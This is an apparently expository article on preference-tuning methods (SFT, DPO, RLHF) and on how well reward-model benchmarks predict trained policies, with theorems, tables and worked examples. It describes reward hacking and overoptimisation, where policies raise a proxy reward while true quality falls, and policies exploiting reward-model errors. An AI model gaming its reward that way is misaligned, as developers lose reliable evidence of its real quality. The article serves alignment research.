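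Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses fails in a simpler way, because even perfect training stops early. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and let m(y) be the average preference probability of y against that model's responses. A response enters the training set in proportion to how often the model produces it and how often it then wins. A policy that fits the training set exactly therefore has π(y) = 2π₀(y)m(y), where the 2 appears because m averages one half. Its win rate on one prompt is the average of m under the new probabilities:

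Σ_y 2π₀(y)m(y)² = 2 · (Var(m) + ¼) = 0.5 + 2 · Var(m).

Averaging over prompts gives Zhang and Ranganath's theorem: the win rate is 0.5 plus twice the average variance of m.

If two responses are equally likely and raters always prefer one of them, the better response has m = 0.75 and the worse has m = 0.25, counting a comparison of a response with itself as 0.5. The variance is 0.0625, so the fine-tuned policy has a win rate of 0.625. It still gives the worse response a quarter of the time, although raters never prefer it. In the three-response example, fine-tuning raises the probability of A only from 0.10 to 0.17 and reaches a win rate of 0.53, while RLHF at β = 1 could reach 0.69.

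One round of fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair can raise the win rate to at most two thirds. If raters compare all three pairs among three sampled responses, at most one response can win both of its comparisons, so by symmetry the first response does so with probability at most one third. The win rate after fine-tuning is the probability that the winner of two draws also beats a third. Either of the two draws can be that winner, so the win rate is twice the first response's probability of winning both comparisons. Best-of-N sampling has the same ceiling at N = 2.

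A stricter filter raises the ceiling. For any rule that decides which responses to keep, Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate is

0.5 + Cov(f, m) / mean(f),

where f(y) is the chance that y passes the filter. This equals the average of m among the responses that pass. If a model's responses range evenly from worst to best and raters always agree on the order, keeping the winner of each pair gives 0.67 and keeping only the top quarter gives 0.875. The developer has to know which responses belong in the top quarter, though, and one comparison per response can't establish that. A model whose responses are all about equally good gains almost nothing from any filter, so Zhang and Ranganath suggest collecting labels on more varied responses.

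### What happened in training

To compare the methods, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023. Their prompts and responses came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant (OASST) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH). They replaced the human raters with another copy of Pythia-2.8b, fine-tuned to judge pairs of responses, which agreed with the human labels 68.8% of the time. They multiplied the log-odds of its judgments by five, so that a preference probability of 0.6 became 0.88, and treated the result as the truth. They used this judge to relabel the training pairs and decide the final win rates on 100 test prompts per dataset.

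Knowing the ground truth makes it possible to calculate the win rate each method should reach on OASST. Supervised fine-tuning roughly matched the win rate predicted by the theorem, as did DPO with a strong penalty. RLHF fell far below its predicted win rate, as did DPO with a weak penalty. In theory, a weaker penalty (smaller β) should always raise the win rate, but the measured win rates went up and down as β decreased.

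An imperfect reward model is the obvious suspect, so they also trained on the true judge. The comparison has a complication. Ordinary RLHF uses the reward of the policy's response alone. Training on the judge's log-odds requires an opponent's response as well, and drawing one at random adds noise. Zhang and Ranganath ran the learned reward model both ways, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The win rates over the starting model, in per cent, were:

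| Dataset and training signal | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, learned reward | 70.5 | 63.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| HH, learned reward minus an opponent's | 51.8 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 |
| HH, true judge | 42.0 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 48.6 |
| OASST, learned reward | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| OASST, learned reward minus an opponent's | 60.7 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| OASST, true judge | 49.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 46.2 |

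The true judge did worse than ordinary RLHF in all eight settings, and worse than the equally noisy version in seven of them. So errors in the reward model don't explain the shortfall. Zhang and Ranganath blame the optimisation, saying the objective had a good solution that reinforcement learning didn't find.

The full comparison had 72 runs, which varied the dataset, β, the function h and the source of the preference probabilities. In 19 of them, the trained model lost to the model it started from more often than it won. No choice of h was consistently best, although comparing them at equal β is not quite fair because the same penalty acts differently on probabilities and on log-odds.

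Final training loss was the best predictor of win rate across these runs. A rank-correlation test gave p = 0.00008 for loss, compared with 0.13 for β and 0.97 for the source of the preference probabilities. With 72 runs, a p-value that small implies a moderate correlation of roughly 0.45. All 72 runs maximised some h-win rate minus a penalty, and for such objectives a lower loss should in theory bring a higher win rate. The result therefore provides no evidence about DPO's loss.

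The diagnosis of poor optimisation rests on ruling out other explanations, and it may partly reflect the setup. Zhang and Ranganath used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, tuned its learning rate on one dataset and left most other settings at the library's defaults. Experiments with a model this small and a judge of the same size can show that a sound objective sometimes produces a worse model, even with a perfect training signal, but not which method suits a current model.

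Results for RLHF look less discouraging on a somewhat larger model. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the HH data and had GPT-5.2 compare its answers with those of the starting model. DPO won 84.3% of comparisons, and four reinforcement learning algorithms won between 80.9% and 84.6%. Some of the optimisation problem remained, as PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 3.0 points over three random seeds, against 0.5 for DPO. A developer who runs PPO once may get a poor result by chance, which supports Zhang and Ranganath's advice to try several seeds.

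### Win rate during DPO training

The first detailed evidence on DPO's loss came in 2024, from models that are now old. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which depends on the policy's own likelihoods. Most of the open models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Both of those models had gone through preference training.

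Perfect training would have produced much higher ranking accuracy. If a share α of raters prefers one response, the ideal solution of DPO or RLHF multiplies the odds of that response over the other by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, enough to reverse most wrong rankings. Using a dataset with several raters per pair, Chen and colleagues calculated that four well-known models should have reached 93% to 99% accuracy at a typical β. The models actually reached 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

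The loss can fall a long way without the policy correcting a ranking. Let c be the log of how many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected response than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). Training starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1 and c = 1, the loss only has to fall to 0.64, but with c = 20 it has to fall below 0.13. Long responses can easily produce a gap of 20, because small differences in likelihood add up over hundreds of words. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8b with DPO, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in loss came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly.

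Chen and colleagues tracked win rate alongside ranking accuracy, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Early in training, the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The validation loss was still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting, and a developer who stopped training when that loss was lowest would have stopped too late. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. They tested this on only one dataset and one model size.

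Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern more widely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO's, a squared loss that penalises deviation from a fixed margin (IPO), and a hinge loss that is zero once the margin is large enough (SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL penalty was weak, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined most, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

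Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against training loss and found almost no relationship. For DPO and SLiC, the pairwise accuracy of the implicit reward was no better a predictor of win rate. For IPO, accuracy and win rate had a weak positive trend, but only because larger models were better at both; the trend disappeared within a single model size. In pretraining, by contrast, a lower loss is a fairly dependable sign of a better model.

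Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to finite datasets, with which many policies can share the lowest loss even though some produce bad responses. Suppose a dataset has two contradictory labels, one for y₁ over y₂ and one for y₂ over y₁, and the reference model makes the two responses equally likely. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also makes them equally likely. Policies that give y₁, y₂ and a third response probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) therefore have the same loss, although the second nearly always gives the third response, which no rater has seen. DPO's place in the table of properties thus depends on ideal data. In a toy experiment with a single labelled preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

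In the summarisation runs, win rate at first improved as the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, and only later declined. A fall in that likelihood therefore does not reliably indicate a worse win rate either.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that a better DPO loss may not bring better responses and can even leave a model worse than it started. They also call early stopping on validation loss unreliable, because that loss is only a loose proxy for response quality. They instead train several DPO models on separate parts of the data and weight each response by the lowest adjusted probability that any of the models gives it. If one model accidentally gives a response too high a probability, the response stays unlikely unless the other models also give it a high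 probability. The combined model consistently improved on DPO with three starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well with one of 34 billion, but it has to run several models to produce one answer.

He et al. found that DPO's pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as KL divergence increased, while its win rate peaked and then fell. In their RLHF run, reward and win rate rose together across the range tested. DPO still had the higher win rate at small divergences, so an objective without correspondence between loss and win rate can be the better choice for a short run that keeps divergence small. As the amount of data increased, pairwise accuracy levelled off at about half of the dataset, but win rate kept improving well beyond that.

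How far the win rate falls after its peak depends on the training settings. In the run that He and colleagues used to compare compute requirements, DPO peaked at a win rate of 84.7% and finished at 84.4%, a drop smaller than the variation between seeds. With a weak penalty, the drop can be much larger, and the validation loss may not reflect it. Judging a few hundred new responses at several checkpoints would reveal a large drop.

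## Does a reward model's accuracy predict the language model it trains?

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem is about policies, so an evaluator can apply it to a reward model only indirectly, by measuring the win rate of a policy selected or trained using that reward model.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, agree that in principle a reward model should be judged only by the language model it trains. But training one for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare pairwise accuracy on a benchmark instead. This works fairly well for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, pairwise accuracy mostly helps to rule out bad reward models, and it can rank the good ones in the wrong order.

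### How accuracy benchmarks are built

RewardBench takes many of its response pairs from existing tests and adds others, such as correct code paired with buggy code. Frick and colleagues object that constructed mistakes differ from the ones a policy makes during training.

The benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena on responses from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. All the responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't score well just by recognising the better language model.

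Individual votes are hard to predict. On hard prompts in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6% of votes. A baseline that prefers the longer response agreed with 59.8%, more than several reward models.

Malik and colleagues avoided votes when they built RewardBench 2. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions that people had typed into chatbots. The method of finding right and wrong answers varies by subject:

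- For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.
- For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked compliance.
- For mathematics, the most common answer among many samples served as the key, and a person then checked every item.
- For off-topic answers, a language model rewrote the prompt slightly and answered the rewritten version.

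Another set contains prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. Newer benchmarks cover more specialised uses, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists some for long documents, images and individual users' preferences.

### Testing the benchmark itself

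To test whether a benchmark predicts policy quality, researchers use each of several reward models to select responses or train a policy under the same settings. They then correlate the reward models' benchmark scores with the measured quality of the resulting policies. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely their rankings agree. Both range from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect).

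Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this without human raters. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much optimising a policy for the proxy raised its ground-truth reward, as a share of the gain from optimising for the ground truth directly. If optimising for the ground truth adds 2 points and optimising for the proxy adds 1.2, the share is 60%.

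Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this result for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

A simple model shows why accuracy might be expected to work better than this. Suppose the proxy reward is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Let d be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the ground truth. A response that scores one point higher on the proxy is then d points better on average, and

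pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d)/π.

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any gain in proxy reward is real, and an accuracy of 90% would mean that about nine tenths of it is. A developer would then need to know only the reward model's accuracy.

When Wen and colleagues selected from more samples, the ground-truth reward hardly fell with some proxy reward models but clearly declined with others of similar accuracy. Independent noise can't produce that decline, so some errors must be concentrated on responses that get high proxy scores. Accuracy counts every error equally, including errors that don't harm the policy.

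### Human votes on the trained models

Wen and colleagues used a reward model as ground truth, so Frick and colleagues' experiment, which used real voters, is more convincing. Frick and colleagues had nine popular reward models each score 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and another of the 16, drawn at random by rank, became the rejected one. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO, then put the nine resulting language models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names and collected 12,190 votes.

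Of the metrics tested, pairwise accuracy on PPE's human votes had the highest Pearson correlation with the trained models' ratings, at 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those ratings.

A reward model's ability to rank whole language models barely predicted the performance of the policy it trained. For example, on hard prompts Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put the 20 language models in almost the same order as the voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure in LMArena's table. The policy it trained finished near the bottom. Errors on single responses can cancel out in a ranking built from thousands of comparisons, but they can still affect DPO, which trains on the single responses.

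The figure of 0.77 needs some caution. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues picked the best predictor after trying many. The policies were also only 44 rating points apart from best to worst, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, though within the margin of error.

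The experiment is also closer to selection than reinforcement learning is. Each reward model scored responses from the starting model once, before training, and never scored the trained policy's responses. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model.

### Good at selecting, poor at training

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For selection, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The selected responses' average score on seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of response mattered less. The correlation would probably be weaker for a stronger model.

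For training, they ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with prompts matching the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
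| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. A Tulu-based reward model scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, yet the policy trained with it reached 60.2. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy.

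A single correlation can mislead here, because three of the 17 reward models had flipped labels. Across all 17, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.7, but without those three it is about −0.7. The benchmark easily identifies a reward model with reversed preferences, but few developers need it for that. For selection, removing the three models lowers the correlation only from about 0.9 to about 0.65.

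Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same base model, but their post-training differed enough to cause the problem. Weakening the KL penalty didn't fix it, and the benchmarks RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench also failed to predict it. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the reward model itself. That seems sensible, though the evidence on lineage comes from three reward models and one policy.

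### Why selection is easier to predict

Best-of-N sampling is almost an accuracy test in itself. Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p, and a reward model picks the correct answer from a mixed pair of its responses with probability a. Best-of-2 sampling then gives a correct answer with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

If a reward model chooses between two independently sampled answers, the chosen answer is correct with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)a, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct and a is the probability that the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. With p = 0.5, raising a from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the probability of a correct choice from 0.60 to 0.65. No other property of the reward model affects this result. With more samples, accuracy predicts the result less closely, but all the candidates still come from a language model that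 doesn't change.

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can make a rare kind of response common. Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of response that the reference model produces once in 10,000 samples. Only about one in 600 sets of 16 samples will contain it, so best-of-16 sampling is nearly safe however badly the reward model overrates it. Training also depends on the gaps between the scores, not just their order. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters had strong accuracy on fixed responses but gave nearly the same score to every candidate in a group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained the best policy.

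In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used an online version of DPO to train language models to write stories. In this version, a judge repeatedly compares two new responses from the current policy. Some judges gave a verdict directly and others reasoned first. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the ground truth. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating.

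When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at a rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same reasoning judge was rated 542, even though that version's accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 83.2% after extra training. Which judge produced the better policy therefore depended on when training stopped.

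This isn't clean evidence against reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the ground-truth judge answers directly, so it may share biases with the direct judges. A follow-up with a different ground-truth judge was inconclusive. The reversal does show that accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories can be a poor guide to training, even when both results are measured against the same ground truth.

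Rewards don't always deteriorate as the policy changes, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four other models and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers. Over the 25,600 samples the policy generated in each run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The improvement in the reward still only partly carried over to the policy, because some groups of samples gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

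### Six reward models are too few

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite pattern. It tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants, using 2,830 questions that each have one answer that follows the user's criteria and one that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, but for meeting the criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO.

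These correlations come from six reward models. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 2 | 2 |

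The correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 differ only because Skywork 8B and 3B swap adjacent ranks, so the difference is not evidence that training is easier to predict than selection. Both correlations are low mostly because InternLM2 1.8B had by far the worst accuracy but came second in both uses. Without it, they would be 0.7 and 0.9.

Ma and colleagues' data can't support their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They defend the rankings with confidence intervals based on about a thousand questions per subject area, but those intervals measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not from the choice of reward models. Their benchmark did better than two earlier sets of personalised preferences, whose correlations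 were between 0.03 and 0.14, but that comparison is also weak because it uses the same six reward models.

The PPO runs were also rather extreme, since each policy had only half a billion parameters and was trained without a KL penalty. Two of the six policies ended up worse than the model they started from.

### Which prompts and responses to test on

The choice of prompts matters most when a reward model will serve a narrow purpose. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34 with those results. Matching the categories didn't help for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with the result on mathematics, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

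An average over categories can also hide a weakness that a policy will exploit. When Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's worst categories, the correlation with human votes rose to 0.80. The gain is small and based on nine reward models, but the reasoning is plausible.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from taking the test responses from the policy that the reward model will serve. Doing so lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response against a middling one for PPO, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further and the reward model has to tell good responses apart.

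*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives more reason to use the policy's own responses. In its experiments with images and captions, higher accuracy did not always improve best-of-N selection. A reward model retrained on checked outputs of the policy got better at choosing captions but worse on the benchmark. Wen and colleagues' reward models all came from one base model and differed mainly in how many labels were randomly wrong, so their experiment may understate how much the source of the responses matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so a benchmark with responses from a single source could give some reward models an unfair advantage.

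More alternatives per prompt make a test harder. A reward model that orders each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would put the right answer above three wrong ones only 51% of the time. The added difficulty helps separate strong reward models whose pairwise scores are all high. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs with lists in which one response must beat all the others. Accuracy on the lists was generally a better predictor of how well a reward model would select from five responses on other tests, but the study didn't include reinforcement learning.

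Labeling more responses per prompt costs more, and the benefit may be small. When Wen and colleagues went from two responses per prompt to five, their correlations rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These increases are within the variation between their test sets. When they held the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses gave a modest benefit for best-of-N that soon faded, and no significant benefit for PPO.

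A developer who wants a reward model to select responses can test it directly by sampling from the actual policy and checking which responses the reward model picks, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recommends. For reinforcement learning, no fixed set of responses has yet proved a reliable substitute for a trial training run with the actual policy.

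## What besides accuracy makes a reward model useful?

Two reward models can select similarly good responses and still train very different policies. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with two alternatives. All three gave similar results in best-of-N sampling, but when each was used to train Llama 3.2 1B with PPO, the policies trained with the two alternatives soon got worse. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the ground-truth reward falls. An accurate reward model can also fail by giving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

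### Reward variance

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms known as policy gradient methods. They sample responses from the policy and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If all the sampled responses get nearly the same score, the adjustment is tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a prompt x, it is the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses, which equals

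½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on the gaps between the scores.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time, a poor answer almost half the time and gibberish once in 10,000 tries. One reward model scores these 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both order every pair correctly and use the same range, but the reward variance is 0.25 with the first and 0.0005 with the second. The second variance is lower because nearly all of that model's range separates gibberish from everything else, and the policy hardly ever writes gibberish.

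The effect on training is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Without a KL penalty, training changes each logit at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − mean reward).

For the good answer, this rate is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.005 with the second, so learning starts out about 50 times slower.

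Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The lower bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy. It holds for ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

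Another of their theorems shows that a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how quickly it trains a policy. For any starting policy with separate logits, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and a very inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With n responses, it orders at most n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs correctly, an accuracy of at most 2/n, or 0.2% for a thousand responses. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy slows training.

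The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often gives the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first and hardly at all from the other. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite probabilities. This may partly explain why the reward models built on Llama improved the Tulu policy so little in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

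### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without reordering the scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, since doubling every score would otherwise quadruple the variance.

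| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

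After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance across the first six rows. The gain's correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between rewards did worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, one of the learned reward models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward itself.

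The negative correlations are largely due to the artificial sixth reward model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The average of variance and accuracy was a better predictor than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations also describe the start of training, when speed matters most. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models usually reached a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

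Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies and found that the most effective one depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most, but it was inaccurate, so the ground-truth reward didn't rise as much. High variance alone therefore doesn't make a reward model useful, since adding random noise to the scores would also increase it.

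Reward variance is easy to measure because it needs only sampled responses and their scores, with no labels. But nobody has established how much variance is enough, and a developer still needs to measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, which requires new labels for each policy. Variance doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

### When a wrong score helps

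Reward variance measured at the start of training can also mislead, because the policy changes as it trains. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training and classifies errors in the proxy reward by their effect on the ground-truth reward.

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad response |
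| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall at the bad response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Benign in a short enough run |
| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

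In their main example, the best response has a ground-truth reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. Suppose there is only one bad response, and the policy starts by giving the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 70% and the bad one 29%. Its mean reward is 0.01 + 0.56 − 0.29 = 0.28. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the mean proxy reward is −0.98. The formula for separate logits then gives these starting rates:

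| Response | Change in logit with correct rewards | Change in logit with the mediocre response scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.007 | 0.01 × (1 + 0.98) = 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.70 × (0.8 − 0.28) = 0.364 | 0.70 × (−1 + 0.98) = −0.014 |
| Bad | 0.29 × (−1 − 0.28) = −0.371 | 0.29 × (−1 + 0.98) = −0.006 |

With the correct rewards, the mediocre response's logit rises about 50 times as fast as the best response's, because the policy produces the mediocre response so much more often. The best response's probability therefore falls to about 0.04%, even though its logit is rising. By then nearly every response earns 0.8, so the gradient has almost vanished. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the best response takes about 15,000 units to reach a probability of 50% with the correct rewards, compared with about 35 when the mediocre response is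 scored wrongly.

Shang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two times can be arbitrarily large if the best response is improbable enough at the start. The problem doesn't show up in the initial reward variance, which in this example is 0.67 with the correct rewards and only 0.04 with the wrong score. The variance collapses only once the policy has settled on the mediocre response.

The wrong score lowers the ground-truth reward at first, because the mediocre response loses probability before the best one has gained much. A run that stopped before about 35 units would do better with the correct rewards.

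The example also assumes that learning one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others. But in a language model, similar responses tend to become more likely together. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one and can even be necessary for it. If training moves their logits in opposite directions, the delay is longer.

A similar stall occurs in real language models. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting constraints that a program could check. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct responses could then work better. In other cases, the policy learned both constraints with half credit and failed without it.

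The result on improbable responses is compatible with the danger that reinforcement learning makes a rare, overrated response common, because the result depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error hardly matters up to a given time if the response's starting probability is below a certain limit. With separate logits, each extra unit of training time divides that limit by about 22,000, so an error that is harmless in a short run can still ruin a long one.

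### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that ignores some of the errors that are probably harmless. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and rejected responses y₁⁻, …, y_K⁻, harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples in which

max_k r(x, y_k⁻) < max{r(x, y⁺), V̄(x)},

where V̄(x) is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. Removing V̄(x) gives ordinary accuracy. Suppose the policy's average score is 0.4. If the preferred response scores 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3, the order is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy overlooks it because training will generally make both less likely. If they score 0.5 and 0.7, the error counts. The metric can be too lenient when the preferred response is excellent, since a below-average score will then push the policy away from something it should learn.

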